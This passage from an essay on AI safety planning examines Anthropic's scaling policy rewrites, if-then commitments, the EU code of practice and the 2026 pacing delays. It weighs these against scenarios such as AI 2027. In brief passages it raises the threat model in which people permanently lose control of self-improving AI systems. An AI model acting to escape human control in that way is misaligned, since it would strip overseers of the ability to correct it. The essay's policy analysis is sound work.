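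The pause commitment changed more. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite. The company now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon catch up, or if all the relevant competitors have strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race against careless rivals, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing.

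Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. It no longer lists specific controls for future capability levels, because the company found such lists too rigid. Anthropic instead publishes a roadmap with dated goals. In February 2026, for example, it gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October. Such a goal is easier to check than a promise to define a capability level, but it covers less than a year.

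One threshold in Anthropic's current policy, for AI that does AI research, can depend on a forecast. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. If capabilities normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would make them grow 81-fold, because two years of growth would fit into one. Anthropic rewrote this threshold twice between April and July 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

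On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document about Anthropic's newest model, dated a day earlier, said the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and acting on the forecast is sensible if the protections take time. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include "moonshot" research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that adequate security does not exist yet.

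### Reasons for a short horizon

Holden Karnofsky made the general case for such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. (He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) A developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain capability, then a certain protection must be in place, and that it will delay the model if necessary. In one of his examples, the capability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure that ordinary users can't easily get the model to do so.

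If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. Someone who thinks X is thirty years away loses little by accepting one, and someone who expects X next year gets protection. Such commitments also avoid the slide that Nordmann described in nanotechnology ethics, because X remains hypothetical until a test shows it. But they still require forecasts. If Y takes two years to build, somebody has to start before the test shows X, and the decision to start depends on how likely X seems.

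Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is more explicit about the assumptions behind a short horizon. They concern AI that matches highly skilled adults at most mental tasks:

1. Developers will keep using roughly today's methods, so safety research on current models will still be relevant.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
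3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but it could be before 2030, so protections should be quick to put into use.
4. AI that does research could speed up its own development.
5. Capabilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing and research effort, without large sudden jumps.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities grow smoothly, and conclude that they can prepare for those that might plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale and leave more distant ones for later. This is reasonable if growth really is smooth, but they assume it is smooth relative to computing and effort, not calendar time. If AI speeds up research, a company could pass through several smooth steps in a few months and have too little time to act on the warnings at each one. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI may have to do more of the safety work.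 That would help with writing tests or checking code, but probably less with construction, legislation or treaties.

Anthropic is less confident that growth will be smooth. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its analysis.

At least one proposal would set two levels at once. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests defining levels by the yearly probability of disaster before any protections, with the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower than the ASL-4 threshold. If ASL-4 began at a risk of one in 10,000 a year, ASL-3 would begin at one in a million. A company could set both thresholds without guessing which capability comes next, but it would then have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk from a system nobody has tested, which is no easier.

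### What the European Union asks developers to forecast

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes a little further than Anthropic's policy. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and makes these demands:

- Where developers define levels of risk by capability, they must include at least one that their model has not yet reached.
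- They must describe in general terms the protections that each level would require.
- They must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The last of these requires developers to forecast timing, which few safety frameworks had done. But the forecast only has to cover the next level, and the code sets no minimum horizon in years. Developers may also study wider trends in computing, algorithms and energy, which the code lists as one of several ways to gather information about risk.

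Comparing the forecast date for the next level with the time needed to build its protections would show whether they are likely to be ready. The code has developers write down the date and list the protections, but it doesn't explicitly require them to say how long the protections would take to build. A regulator could easily add that question. If a developer expected to reach the next level in 6 to 18 months but needed 24 months to build a protection, the regulator would have reason for alarm.

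### A two-year protection and a six-month model

Companies often release stronger models within each family. Suppose that a markedly more capable model appears every six months, that one of them will have a dangerous capability, and that protection takes 24 months to build. A company that starts work *n* models before the dangerous one has 6*n* months, so it finishes 24 − 6*n* months late.

| Models it looks ahead | Time available | Protection is late by | Models released without it, if the company doesn't wait |
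|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 18 months | 3 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 2 |
| 3 | 18 months | 6 months | 1 |
| 4 | 24 months | On time | 0 |

Under the 2023 policy, a company that planned one model ahead would have paused for 18 months. The pause would have been expensive, but the company's own model would not have endangered anyone in the meantime. The promise to pause therefore made the short horizon tolerable. Without that promise, people could spend the same 18 months using three dangerous models with inadequate protection.

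Anthropic could reply that an 18-month pause would be useless if others didn't join it. Dario Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A competitor would probably reach the same capability before the pause ended. This is a serious objection to relying on a pause, but it also makes starting early more valuable, since a company that begins preparing four models ahead doesn't need to pause.

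The table also assumes that the company knows which model will be dangerous. Claude Mythos Preview beat the trend by seven months. A company looking one model ahead has only six months of warning, so an error that large would use up all of it.

Many protections are much quicker to build, so the right planning horizon depends on the protection, as with Mosca's rule for replacing encryption. If a filter takes four months to build, looking one model ahead is enough, but a company might reasonably plan its security four models ahead.

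### Several generations within months

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows how this calculation could fail. A fictional company uses each AI system to speed up research on the next. The company has Agent-2 in January 2027, Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 in September, and in one of the two endings it builds Agent-5 before the end of the year. In that ending, three new generations follow Agent-2 in less than twelve months, about one every four months, so work on a protection that takes two years to develop would have to start about six generations ahead.

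If the intervals keep shrinking, even that may not be enough. Suppose that the next model takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before. The fourth model then arrives after

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 11.25 months,

instead of 24. However many models the company looks ahead, the total never reaches twelve months, so the two-year protection is always late. Anyone who thinks this is likely has to start the protection before the acceleration begins, or slow the acceleration down.

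Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour slowing down. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they expected AI to begin improving itself in this way within 2 to 10 years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they now propose delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 is some evidence for their view, since doubling the pace would cut a six-month interval between models to three months, and work on a protection that takes two years to develop would have to start eight models ahead. But a single doubling is much less than the scenario describes, and the pace could level off if chips or experiments become the bottleneck.

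### Resilience without a date

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with almost all of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology. They also think estimates of the probability of a distant AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. For instance, they argue that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power and leave society badly exposed if one of them failed.

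They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the source. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. Faster software updates help against hackers whether or not they use AI. A government can justify these measures without agreeing on a date for superintelligence, and they are useful even if it never comes. Post-quantum encryption had the same advantage when the first alarm came from AI instead of a quantum computer.

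Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it. But slow adoption can also hold back defenders. A hospital that takes ten years to reorganise around AI may also take ten years to replace its vulnerable equipment, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out. Slow institutions therefore take longer to build resilience, but not every danger is delayed. This is a reason to start early, which Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome, but it means their approach also needs a long planning horizon, even if the forecast it relies on can be much less specific.

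Resilience also works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. It offers less protection against the outcome Kokotajlo and colleagues fear most, in which people permanently lose control of AI systems. The two groups disagree mainly about how much weight to give that possibility.

### The November 2026 delay

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that investing in protections was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that protections could keep up. In a second essay, on 30 November, he announced a first step. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision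 (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation to slow it down, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

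The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later run can start with better methods. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to study waiting periods. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of capping the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable.

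| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
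| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap of 15 per cent on computing for capabilities research | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the same group or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The model also assumes that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because a waiting period applies to every new AI model and its effects accumulate, while a delay to one training run happens once.

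Anthropic's stated purpose for the six-week delay was to protect its next model, so it would be unfair to judge the delay only by the two to three days. The company can use the full six weeks to improve its security before the new weights exist and can be stolen. But six weeks makes little difference to a protection that takes two years to develop. If the next model were the dangerous one and work began six months before its original date, the delay would make the protection 16.5 months late instead of 18. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't easily check, but faking the announcement would be risky because many employees would know.

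Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to waiting until a particular model looks dangerous before slowing down. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. He also argues that rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas one that slows down now has already made a sacrifice. Anthropic's original promise to pause, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lasted 29 months, which supports him on this point. He concedes that a pause could last too long, either delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary get ahead.

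Slowing down together would require tools to measure what each company is doing, and those take time to build too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). An international agreement would probably take much longer. If it took six years, as the biological weapons treaty did, a company releasing a new model every six months would release twelve in that time.
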